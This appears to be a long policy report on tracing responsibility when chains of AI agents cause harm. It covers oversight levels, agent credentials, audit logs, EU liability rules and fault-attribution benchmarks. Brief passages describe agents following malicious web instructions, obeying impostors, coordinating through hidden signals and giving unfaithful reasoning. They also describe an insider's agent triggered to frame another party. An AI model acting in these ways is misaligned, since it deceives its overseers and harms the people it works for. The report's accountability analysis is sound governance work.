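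In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

The judges worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone counted as having made a decision, the agency would owe the woman no explanation of the score. The bank would owe her one but generally could not give it, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. After the ruling, an agency in SCHUFA's position needs one of the exceptions in Article 22 to produce such scores. The CJEU left the German court to check whether German law provided one.

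The credit-data firm's agent is in roughly the same position as SCHUFA was. The GDPR protects only natural persons, so a supplier that is a company cannot use Article 22. But suppose the supplier is a woman trading in Germany under her own name, and the agent rates her "high risk". The investigator should find out how often the retailer's agent drops suppliers with that rating. If it drops 98 out of 100, the rating probably counts as the decision, and she can ask the credit-data firm for meaningful information about how its agent reached it. If it drops only 30 out of 100 because it also weighs delivery records and prices, her argument is much weaker.

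The CJEU did not have to consider an intermediary like the sourcing firm. If that firm's agent only passes the rating on, the court's reasoning applies fairly well. But if the agent adds its own data and produces a new rating, the retailer may be drawing strongly on that rating instead. The credit-data firm may also not know how much weight others give its answers, even though its legal duties depend on that weight.

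When the supplier is a company, the same reasoning has no legal force, but it can still help an investigator. An employee's signature at the retailer is little evidence that she was in control if she follows the credit rating 98 times out of 100. The investigator should look instead at whoever produced the rating. The ruling does not help with the $300,000, because the woman's case was about access to data and its erasure, not compensation.

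### The case for oversight, and where to put the human

Many defenders of human oversight accept that having a person approve every action doesn't work. They would involve people only in decisions where human judgment can make a difference, and which decisions those are depends on what the agent does by itself. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper by four UK regulators, distinguishes five levels of autonomy.

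| Level | What the system does | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Does only what the user asks at that moment | Starting every action |
| Assistant | Plans a few steps and proposes the next one | Carrying out the proposals |
| Operator | Completes a limited workflow from start to finish and reports back | Authorising the workflow |
| Collaborator | Starts and coordinates work without constant prompting | Approving high-impact decisions |
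| Autonomous actor | Makes decisions, manages resources and improves itself | Safety controls such as budget limits and a kill switch |

In March 2026 the DRCF put most practical deployments at the assistant and operator levels. The retailer's buying agent looks like an operator, since it completes supplier reviews by itself. But the retailer also gave it the power to end a $300,000 contract without a person's approval. That is surely a high-impact decision, and the DRCF expects a person to approve those even when the agent is a collaborator.

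Risk-based review would restore that check. According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a human. If 2% of the retailer's 1,200 hourly decisions fall into that group, one reviewer has 24 to examine each hour, which takes her 48 minutes. The weak point is choosing which decisions to flag. The retailer can easily flag every decision that ends a contract, but the query to the credit-data firm's agent looked routine, so nobody there would have reviewed the answer that did the damage. And even when a model had filtered out much of the routine work, Yan's participants still approved 46% of the unrequested actions.

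Sampling suits the decisions that nobody flags. If the reviewer checks a random 2.5% of them after the event, she has only a 1 in 40 chance of seeing any particular bad decision. But if an agent makes the same mistake 100 times, the chance that her sample includes at least one case is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92%. Sampling would probably not have helped this supplier, but it could well reveal that an agent keeps confusing companies with similar names. Reviewing in batches may help her notice such patterns. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together.

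A company can test whether the reviewer is still paying attention by planting known errors among the agent's proposals. If she catches only 12 out of 20, the company knows she is missing many errors and can give her a break, a different task or more training. It has to withdraw any planted error she approves, or it will drop a sound supplier because of a test. The score may also overstate how well she catches real errors if the planted ones are more obvious.

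The most promising proposal is to have people set limits in advance, such as barring agents from ending any contract worth more than $50,000. Yan's results look discouraging, but most participants avoided setting firm limits. Where they chose "never", the rule blocked all 31 unrequested actions it covered. In practice, software also has to recognise which actions a rule covers. In a separate test by Yan, a model that sorted agents' tools by their likely consequences failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. A limit on contract value is easier to enforce, because a program only has to compare two numbers.

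The investigator can also question the manager at the retailer who set the limit at $50,000 or decided not to have one. That manager had time to think about the decision.

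## Linking each agent to a person or organisation

An investigator can question the manager who set that limit because she knows which company ran the buying agent. That link is easy to establish because the supplier had a contract with the retailer, but the links further along are harder. The retailer's log may show only that something called "credit-agent-12" sent the words "high risk" through the sourcing firm's system. Even if that answer caused the whole loss, the supplier cannot sue credit-agent-12, question it under oath or collect $300,000 from it. The supplier needs the name of a person or company that a court can summon, and finding that name is called principal attribution.

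Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that even with perfect logs, no one can trace a harmful action to a responsible party unless each agent has an identity that others can verify. Srinivasan would tie every agent to its developer. That helps if the product had a defect, but all three companies may have bought their agents from the same vendor, in which case every step would be traced to the same developer. The supplier also needs to know who deployed each agent.

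### Building the chain

The basic tool is a digital signature. The signer keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check that a message came from someone who holds the secret key, and that nobody has altered it since. A credential is a signed statement about whoever presents it, such as "this agent works for the retailer".

Each running copy of an agent needs its own identity. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, writes that engineers have often confused the identity of a piece of software with that of a particular instance. If the retailer runs 40 copies of the same buying agent, an investigator has to know which copy dropped the supplier, because each may have had different instructions. SPIFFE, an open framework for giving ordinary programs cryptographic identities, could do the same for agents.

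The credential also has to name the principal. Many agents use an employee's login. Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) gives the example of an agent that exports a customer list at 2 a.m. because it has read malicious instructions on a web page. Every log then records a legitimate export by an employee. A remedy has existed since January 2020 as an extension to OAuth, the standard that lets an application act on someone's account without the password. With the extension, a single token names both the person who delegated the task and the agent carrying it out. The retailer's token could contain both "purchasing department" and "buying agent 17".

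When an agent passes work on, it should pass on only the permissions that the work requires. For the supplier review, the delegations might look like this:

| Who delegates | Which agent receives the permission | What the signed permission covers |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer | Its buying agent | Review 300 suppliers, spend up to $500 on reports and recommend changes, until Friday |
| The buying agent | The sourcing firm's agent | Assess supplier 4471 and spend up to $50, until 6 p.m. today |
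| The sourcing firm's agent | The credit-data firm's agent | Produce one report on supplier 4471 for up to $20, within an hour, without delegating further |

If P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the sets of actions that the three permissions allow, the rule is:

P₃ ⊆ P₂ ⊆ P₁

Each set of permissions must fit within the previous one, so no agent can gain a power that the retailer never gave. Each delegator signs the permission it grants and attaches the earlier ones, so the credit-data firm can trace the request back to the retailer.

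These signatures cover only the requests, but the damage came from the answers, so each agent should also sign its reply and link it to the request it answers. Otherwise, the supplier might be able to prove that somebody asked the credit-data firm for a report, but not that the firm's agent rated the supplier "high risk".

A chain of credentials is useless if nobody checks it before an important action. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for organisations whose customers are starting to send agents, recommends checking who sent each consequential request, whether the customer's permission covers that exact action, and whether the action is within the organisation's own limits. If the request passes, the service carries it out and issues a receipt. The same checks would work inside the retailer. With them in place, the program that ends contracts would have rejected the buying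 agent's request if the agent had permission only to recommend changes, and the supplier would still have its account.

Principals must also be able to withdraw a permission. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises its procurement agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checks its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasts several days, so it closes a deal above $10,000. If the permission had expired every 15 minutes, the agent could have used the old limit for at most 15 minutes after the correction before having to fetch the new one.

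### Where the supplier's chain breaks

The most ordinary way to lose the link between an agent and a responsible person is to use a shared account. In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team in a hurry that connects a procurement agent to the ordering system through an existing account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find that the agent has placed orders that broke the company's spending rules and changed suppliers' bank details. The agent has no named sponsor, so nobody is on record as responsible for it. If all 40 of the retailer's agents used one such account, the log would show only that "procurement" dropped the supplier, not which agent did it.

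*Back to the Future*, a post by the US standards agency NIST, lists other shortcuts with the same result. Companies give agents long-lived API keys, which are passwords for programs, and anyone with a copy of a key can use it. Employees share their passwords with agents, or run agents on their own computers under their own accounts.

Another difficulty is that the sourcing firm's agent probably works for many retailers. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* notes that an agent may act for several principals within a single task. Suppose the agent collects questions from 60 retailers and sends them to the credit-data firm in one batch, under the sourcing firm's own credential. The credit-data firm then knows its direct customer but not which retailer wanted the report on supplier 4471, or why. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires* describes this as the usual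 weak point, since the last service in a chain often receives only the credential of the agent just before it. The sourcing firm could avoid the problem by using a separate token for each retailer's request.

The OAuth extension also lets a token list earlier agents. But under the standard, a service decides whether to grant access based on the current agent and the person it acts for, and treats the earlier names as information only. Darinor observes that nobody yet enforces the chain of agents.

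Sub-agents can keep running after the agent that created them shuts down. Suppose the buying agent starts a helper to watch for court filings about supplier 4471, then finishes its work and shuts down. The retailer cancels the buying agent's credential, but the helper has its own and keeps reporting a bankruptcy that belongs to a company with a similar name. An investigator trying to find out who runs the helper finds only the identity of an agent that no longer exists. The retailer can prevent this by making the helper's credential stop working when the buying agent's does, and by putting the retailer's name in both. If the helper runs at another company, the retailer also depends on that company to switch it off.

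Even an unbroken chain shows only whose agent acted, which is enough to know whom to question but not whose idea the action was. In the two-week test that *Agents of Chaos* reports, some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and agents were vulnerable to people posing as the owner. An agent that a stranger has talked into something still presents valid credentials.

### What exists in late 2026

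Much of the American work on agent identity involves the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to IDMWORKS, an identity-management company, NIST's AI centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-written standards, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agent authentication and identity.

That month, NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It consists mostly of questions, including how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how to bind its identity to a human's. It also lists existing standards that might answer them, such as OAuth and SPIFFE. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo,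 2026), and NIST plans a project to demonstrate the methods in practice. The centre's project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for "super intelligence", the US administration's name for AI), still gives the status as "Soliciting Comments". NIST has meanwhile published blog posts, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

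The first phase of the project covers agents inside organisations, where companies have more control. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. This order is sensible, but it means the project will help the retailer identify its own agents well before it helps anyone identify agents belonging to a stranger.

The groups that write internet standards are also at an early stage. Flanagan (2026), in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, reports that the OAuth working group spent September examining whether its old assumptions still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Its proposals vary in maturity, and being discussed does not make them standards. The IETF, which maintains OAuth, was still debating the scope and charter of a possible group at a November meeting on tracing delegation between agents. US agencies also have no unified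 system for establishing an agent's identity, according to Doug Cossa, an official quoted in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an agent publishes an "agent card", a file that lists its provider, skills and address, and how others should log in. The provider can sign the card. A2A uses ordinary web login methods to establish who is calling, so the messages themselves don't have to name the person or organisation the calling agent acts for.

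The most developed credentials are for payments. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses "mandates" signed by the buyer. If the buyer is present, they sign the exact basket. Otherwise they sign limits beforehand, such as "running shoes, under $100, by Friday", and the shop can check that the agent's order fits them. Mastercard has a similar scheme, Agent Pay, which Reid and colleagues report launched in Australia in January 2026 for some customers of two banks. The shop, the shop's bank and the customer's bank can each tell that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched comparable systems over the same period.

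Researchers have proposed credentials for agents in general. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) suggests giving each instance of an AI system an ID, much as each aircraft has a registration. After an incident, investigators could use the ID to find information about the instance and work out whom to investigate. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes linking three tokens: one that identifies the user, one that identifies the agent and one that records what the user has allowed the agent to do.

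Public registries of agents also exist, but Reid and colleagues consider them largely immature. MIT's Project NANDA is building one that would give agents reputation scores based partly on other agents' reports. In the AI Village experiment, agents have added themselves to public registries.

| Credential | What a valid one proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Signed A2A agent card | Whoever holds a certain key published this description of the agent | That the description is true, or for whom the agent is working now |
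| Payment mandate | Somebody with the buyer's key approved this basket or these limits | That the buyer understood the terms, or that nobody manipulated the agent |
| Card-network agent scheme | A recognised agent paid with a particular customer's card | That the customer wanted this purchase |
| Registry entry | Somebody, or some agent, registered under this name | That the name is real, unless the registry checks it |
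| Delegation token of the kind South and colleagues propose | An identified user gave this agent these permissions | That the agent used them sensibly |

The card schemes are the strongest of these for identifying who an agent acts for, because a bank has already checked who its customer is. They wouldn't help the supplier, though. Nobody paid for anything when the buying agent dropped it, so there would be no mandate to examine and no bank to ask. Dropping a supplier can do as much harm as a bad purchase, but payment systems don't record it.

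### How many agents identify themselves

The best figures on disclosure come from the AI Agent Index, which researchers at MIT, Cambridge and elsewhere compile from public information. The latest edition covers 30 prominent agents. Its data run to the end of 2025 (University of Cambridge, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*), so they are almost a year old.

According to Particle.news' *MIT Index Finds AI Agents Proliferating With High Autonomy*, 21 of the 30 agents do not disclose that they are automated. Seven publish stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them. Many instead imitate human traffic, for example by presenting themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser or connecting from home internet addresses. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) notes that this complicates fraud detection for retailers and attribution when something goes wrong.

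The Index probably misses some disclosure because it relies on what developers publish. Developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% had responded by the time it was published. Even if every agent disclosed that it was an AI, that would not tell the supplier whom the agent works for. There seem to be no comparable figures for how many agents carry a credential that names their principal.

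### Privacy, home-run agents and other objections

Privacy is the most serious objection. Flanagan imagines an agent looking for a flight that suits its user's medical condition, stays under a set price and gets her to a job interview she is keeping secret from her employer. If the agent used the same identifier with the airline, the pharmacy and the recruiter, somebody could combine their records and learn a great deal about her.

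A service doesn't always need her name, though. As Flanagan notes, it can check that an agent has authority for an action without knowing who granted it. The agent could use a different identifier with each service, while an identity company kept her real name and released it only under a court order. Number plates work roughly like this, since anyone can note one down but not everyone can find out who owns the car. However, the identity company would hold a list that both hackers and governments would like to have.

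That list would be especially dangerous for people who use agents to speak anonymously. The US Supreme Court struck down a ban on anonymous campaign leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), and a rule that every agent must name its user would probably face a similar challenge. It seems better to require identification only for agents that spend money, make or end contracts, or change someone's account. This rule would cover the supplier's case without affecting most speech, but it would not cover the unidentified agent that published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer.

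People who run open-source agents at home can ignore any such rule, and some will. Services should therefore not rely on identification alone, but they can still decide what an unidentified agent may do. For software that arrives without evidence of who sent it, Loosemore recommends limits on the action, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer, a receipt and a way to undo the result. The retailer could let its buying agent read unsigned answers for research but never let it end a contract because of one.

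Even when a foreign operator complies fully, the supplier may be unable to recover the $300,000. The credential might correctly name a company that has no assets and is registered in a country whose courts will not help the supplier. Knowing the name still lets others refuse to deal with that company.

Thieves can also steal credentials, so a signature can identify an innocent company. NIST describes a partial defence called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession. An agent has to show with each request that it holds a secret key as well as the token, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens. These protections fail if the thief controls the machine that holds the key. A court should therefore treat a valid signature as strong evidence that a company's agent acted, but let the company show that someone stole the key.

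The cost to small firms is harder to judge while the standards are unsettled. A small credit-data firm would probably rent its identity system from a large vendor. Reid and colleagues cite a warning from South and colleagues that such systems are prone to lock-in. If vendors' systems don't work together, the firm may have to pay for several or lose customers. Large platforms might also use identity checks to keep out agents that are bad for their business, such as shopping agents that skip advertisements.

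The retailer can fix the weakest point in the supplier's case without waiting for a standard. Its contract with the sourcing firm could require the firm to name, in every answer, each company whose agent contributed to it. The sourcing firm already knows who its data providers are, so it would have to add little more than a line to each message.

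## Keeping records that show what the agents did

Once the supplier knows which three companies to approach, it needs to find out what their agents did. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of who instructed which agent, what the agents sent each other and what each of them did. Most agents already produce logs, but engineers usually design them for fixing software. The buying agent dropped the supplier without a crash or an error message, so a log that keeps only errors would contain nothing about it.

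### One handoff, written out

Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of every handoff between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. An investigator would also need the agent's permissions, to tell whether it exceeded them, and its tool calls (the searches, database queries and payments it made), to see where its information came from. She also needs the exact version of the model, because a rerun on a different version proves little, and the name of somebody who can answer her questions.

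For the exchange between the sourcing firm's agent and the credit-data firm's agent, the two entries might look like this:

| Field | Request from the sourcing firm | Reply from the credit-data firm |
|---|---|---|
| Time sent | 14:02:11 | 14:02:19 |
| Agent | sourcing-agent-3 | credit-agent-12 |
| Principal | The sourcing firm, on a task from the retailer | The credit-data firm |
| Person who answers for the agent | Head of supplier research | Head of company data |
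| Developer, model and version | Vendor A, version 5.1 | Vendor A, version 4.8 |
| Standing instructions | Version 12: rate each supplier and give the main reason | Version 7: report any bankruptcy and how certain the match is |
| Permission | One report on supplier 4471, up to $20, within an hour, no further delegation | Signature and limits checked at 14:02:12 |
| Tool calls | Looked up the supplier's company number | Searched the bankruptcy register by name and opened the second of three results |
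| Message | Credit report wanted on supplier 4471, with its name and company number | High risk; bankruptcy found; match 62% certain |
| Earlier message it acts on | The retailer's request of 14:01:50 | The sourcing firm's request of 14:02:11 |

The credit-data firm's agent searched by name even though it had the supplier's company number. If the next entry shows that the sourcing firm's agent passed on "high risk; bankruptcy found" without the 62%, the investigator has found two mistakes in a few minutes. If the companies had kept only the final answer, she would have little more than the words "high risk".

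### Making changes visible

A company facing a $300,000 claim has a reason to edit its log. Du and Chen (2026) point out in *Audita* that debugging logs do not establish who wrote an entry, what order the entries came in, or whether any are missing.

A hash chain deals with part of this. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In the chain, each fingerprint covers both the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

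fingerprint *n* = H(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1)

Suppose the credit-data firm changes "62%" to "98%" in entry 5,000. The fingerprint of that entry no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But the firm can recalculate them all in seconds. The chain is therefore useful only if somebody outside the firm holds a recent fingerprint. If the firm sends its latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour, it can secretly rewrite only the entries it has made since it last sent one.

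Signed receipts protect the messages themselves. The credit-data firm signs its reply, and the sourcing firm sends back a signed receipt containing the reply's fingerprint. Each company then holds a record the other signed, so the credit-data firm cannot deny that it rated the supplier "high risk", and the sourcing firm cannot claim that it never received the warning about the uncertain match.

Du and Chen combine these methods in a system meant for factories and warehouses, where AI agents command robots. Each signed message lists the earlier messages it acts on. A shared recorder stores the message with a delivery receipt, and at fixed intervals seals everything received so far into the chain. The machine vendor, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the same seal, so none of them can rewrite the record. If somebody deletes a message, the deletion can be detected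 because other messages and receipts still refer to it.

A sealed message can still be false, and a record doesn't cover what happened outside it. If an employee at the sourcing firm had privately told its agent to leave out warnings, the shared record would show only that a warning disappeared. Du and Chen also describe how an insider could frame an innocent party. The insider's agent behaves well until it receives a certain message from the innocent party's agent, then does something harmful and cites that message as its reason. Every entry in the record is genuine, and the harm would not have happened without the cited message. Investigators should therefore treat a citation as an agent's claim about why it acted, and check it like any other claim.

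### A common format

Records from different companies are easier to compare if their agents exchange forms instead of free text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends such structured messages mainly to reduce the risk that unintended instructions pass from one agent to another. They also help investigators. If the form has a required field for the certainty of a match, the sourcing firm's agent cannot omit the 62% without leaving a blank, and a simple program can reject incomplete forms. The form can also define a word such as "inactive" so that companies use it in the same sense.

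The most widely discussed format for the logs comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording how a request travels through computer systems. It represents a task as a trace made up of "spans", each of which covers one operation, such as calling an agent or running a tool, and records when it began and ended. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets standard names for the recorded details, including the agent's ID and version, the conversation, the model the software requested and the model that produced the response. The two models can differ because software may request a model by its general name and get a specific dated version.

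A company can follow these conventions and still record very little of what an investigator wants. The conventions always require the type of operation and the company supplying the model, but they require the agent's ID only where it applies. Instructions and messages are "opt-in", so they stay out of the trace unless somebody switches them on. A default trace could show that credit-agent-12 took eight seconds and produced 180 tokens (small units of text) without containing the words "high risk". The conventions have fields for an agent's name and description, but none for the principal when a company creates an agent, so the retailer would have to add one.

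The format is also still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), a database company, one earlier version renamed the field for the model's supplier, so an investigator comparing two companies' logs may find the same fact under two names.

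### What the EU requires and Singapore recommends

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems, and those duties will not start until December 2027 at the earliest. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. As artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows, the law gives a minimum list of contents only for remote biometric identification:

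- when each use started and ended
- which database the system searched
- what input produced a match
- who verified the result

For every other high-risk system, the developer has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not cover messages between agents or protecting logs from tampering.

Two further articles cover how long companies must keep the logs. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, applies to developers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers. Developers and deployers must both keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Deployers must also cooperate with the authorities.

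Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If the retailer rented a high-risk agent from a vendor that stored the logs on its servers, the retailer might have almost nothing to keep, and an investigator would have to ask the vendor. Since reviewing suppliers is not on the Act's high-risk list, none of the three companies would have to log anything under these articles.

Singapore's framework covers more of what happened to the supplier, but it is guidance and doesn't require anyone to keep records. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced it on 22 January, and IMDA published version 1.5 in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework recommends that companies log each step of an agent's work and each interaction between agents. It also recommends that they tie every agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human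 user or a department, record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular person, and prevent anyone from deleting the record of a failure.

When a company buys an agent from a vendor, the framework also advises asking for features such as logs of tool calls and access history. If the vendor can't provide them, the company should consider another product or give the agent less access to sensitive data.

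IMDA tells companies to choose what to log based on their own objectives, such as stopping or debugging a failing agent, and to prioritize high-risk activities such as database updates and payments. Logs chosen this way would probably show the buying agent removing the supplier from the retailer's database, but they might well miss the routine register search at the credit-data firm, where the trouble began. A company that chooses its logs to meet its own needs has little reason to consider what an outsider would need two years later.

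### Why good records may still not be enough

Signed receipts prove what passed between two companies, but each company still keeps its own log, so only the credit-data firm's log would show the register search. The retailer can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the sourcing firm to keep its records, produce them in a dispute and demand the same from its own data providers.

Even all the logs together may be hard to read, because they would preserve the agents' messages without explaining them. Reid and colleagues' list of failures that concern researchers includes agents whose messages drift into forms that people cannot follow and agents that coordinate through hidden signals.

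An agent's written reasoning can help explain why it acted. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and IMDA recommends logging it. When Google and Singapore government agencies tested agents that fill in applications for social assistance, the agents often included personal details that the application didn't need. The logged reasoning showed that an agent sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to pass on everything it knew. The testers could use this to write more specific instructions.

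But IMDA also warns, citing research by Anthropic, that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did. An investigator should treat it as a lead and compare it with the tool calls. Suppose the buying agent cites late deliveries in its reasoning. If the log shows that the agent never opened the delivery records and nobody had sent it any, that explanation cannot be right. If the agent did open them, the explanation could be true, but the agent may still have based its decision on the credit rating.

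Full logs also expose information that companies have good reason to protect. The messages may contain personal data, and the credit-data firm's instructions may reveal how it rates companies. One solution is to put only a fingerprint (a cryptographic hash) of each message in the shared record and store the text privately. A court that later obtains the text can check that it matches the fingerprint. But a rating has only a few possible values, so an outsider could fingerprint each one and see which matches. To prevent this, the firm should add a long random number to the text before fingerprinting it.

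Deletion is harder to reconcile with good evidence. Data protection law overrides the AI Act's six-month minimum where the two conflict. datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, calls the six months a "legal baseline" for planning how long to keep data. Companies that want to hold as little personal data as possible may well treat the minimum as the normal period. Deleting a message's text and keeping only its fingerprint protects the person's privacy, but an investigator can then prove that the message existed without being able to read it.

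The quantity of data need not be a major obstacle for the supplier if every log entry carries a task number. If the retailer's 40 agents make 1,200 decisions an hour around the clock, and each decision produces 25 log entries, six months of records contain about 131 million entries. Nobody can read them all, but a search for the task that reviewed supplier 4471 might return 25. IMDA sees more difficulty in monitoring, where a company has to identify dangerous events as they happen. Quantity also matters when a harm arises from many separate tasks, as when two pricing programs push each other's prices up, because no single task number connects the entries.

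No studies seem to have measured how often human investigators with good logs correctly identify the fault. The nearest figures are for language models that read logs to find it. Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time, though newer models may do better.

A company may also decide it is safer to record little. A detailed log helps it show that it was careful only if it was. The retailer's lawyers might reasonably worry that a log of 10,000 unread warnings would be the supplier's best evidence. Whether keeping few records protects the company depends largely on how courts treat missing records.

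### How courts and regulators get the records

In the United States, a party to a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from its opponent before trial and can subpoena them from other companies. The supplier could therefore sue the retailer and still seek the credit-data firm's logs. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has a duty to keep relevant records, but before then it usually has no such duty. If it breaks that duty by destroying electronic records to keep them from the other side, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets the judge tell the jury to presume that the records were unfavourable to the company. A supplier that loses an account to an agent should therefore write to all three companies at once and ask them to stop deleting records.

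European claimants often have weaker rights to see an opponent's documents. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), strengthens those rights for claims about defective products, and it counts software as a product. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026.

Suppose a family's assistant agent deals with a photo shop's agent and ends up deleting the family's photographs. If the mother sues the developer of the assistant, the directive works like this:

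1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. It can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them, and can require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the developer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the assistant was defective.
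4. If the loss is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused it.
5. The developer can try to disprove either presumption.

The power to demand an understandable form is valuable here, because a developer could otherwise comply by handing over 131 million log entries.

The presumption in step 3 may not apply to a developer that never recorded anything, because it has nothing to withhold. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the court to presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and proving it is excessively difficult, particularly because the technology is complex. The claimant might also argue that a high-risk system without the logging that Article 12 requires fails a mandatory safety requirement, which can lead to a separate presumption.

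A claimant has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. A company that keeps its logs for only six months may have deleted them long before that deadline.

The directive doesn't cover the supplier's lost contract. Only individuals, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death or injury, damage to property that is not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The supplier would more likely have to prove that somebody was careless, and the EU has no equivalent rules for such claims. A draft from the Council of the European Union refers to a planned AI liability directive with common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for them, but the EU has since withdrawn the proposal.

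Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps that the withdrawal left and the case for new rules in an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that by late October EU lawmakers were split over whether to bring liability rules back.

### Records that somebody has to explain

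A company could keep a perfect hash chain for ten years and still be accountable to no one, if nobody had the right to question it about what the chain shows. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a similar gap among companies preparing for the AI Act. When they are asked to show who oversees a system, they produce an organisational chart. Better evidence would be the reviewer's name, what she has authority to decide, what makes her intervene, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

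One of IMDA's case studies comes closer. Dayos, a software company, uses an agent to handle internal IT requests. The agent resolves the simplest 60%, such as password resets, without an engineer, and records its reasoning and a confidence score each time. A designated reviewer regularly checks a sample of these records, and the company can correct any errors she finds because all of these actions are reversible. But the reviewer works for Dayos, so the arrangement would not help an outsider the agent had harmed.

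The retailer could give its suppliers a similar right by promising in their contracts that, if an agent drops them, a named manager will explain why in writing within ten days and include the supporting records. It can test beforehand whether it could keep that promise by picking ten suppliers that its agents dropped last month and giving the logs to an employee who did not help build the system. For each supplier, she has to find out what information led to the decision, whether the agent had permission to make it, and which manager can explain it. If she fails on four of the ten, the retailer can find out what was missing while its partners still have their own logs.

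## Dividing responsibility among several agents' owners

Even if the supplier obtains all three companies' logs, it still has to show which agents caused it to lose the account before a court can divide the $300,000 loss among their owners. People can search the logs by hand, but since 2025 researchers have tried to use language models to do it.

### Finding the faulty step

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, started this work with a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 groups of agents. Three experts marked the agent at fault in each log and the "decisive error", meaning the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The marking took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their answers.

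Du and Chen cite scores of 53.5% for finding the right agent and 14.2% for finding the right step. These scores come from giving these logs to a language model, mostly GPT-4o. The model did best on the agent when it read a whole log at once, and on the step when it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake. Random guessing would have scored about 21% on the agent and 12% on the step. On the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, the model almost never found the right step.

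Later methods do much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both use a model to first work out which earlier steps each step took information from. In one log, a web-browsing agent fetched a film ranking at step 12. At step 16 another agent overlooked a film while comparing two top tens, and at step 19 the group answered "five" instead of "six". Deng and colleagues' method traced the wrong answer to step 16.

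| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result on each measure | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 58 logs from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 logs from automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When, all 184 logs | 72.3% | 52.7% |
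| Deng and colleagues, best model | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs (89 for the agent) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

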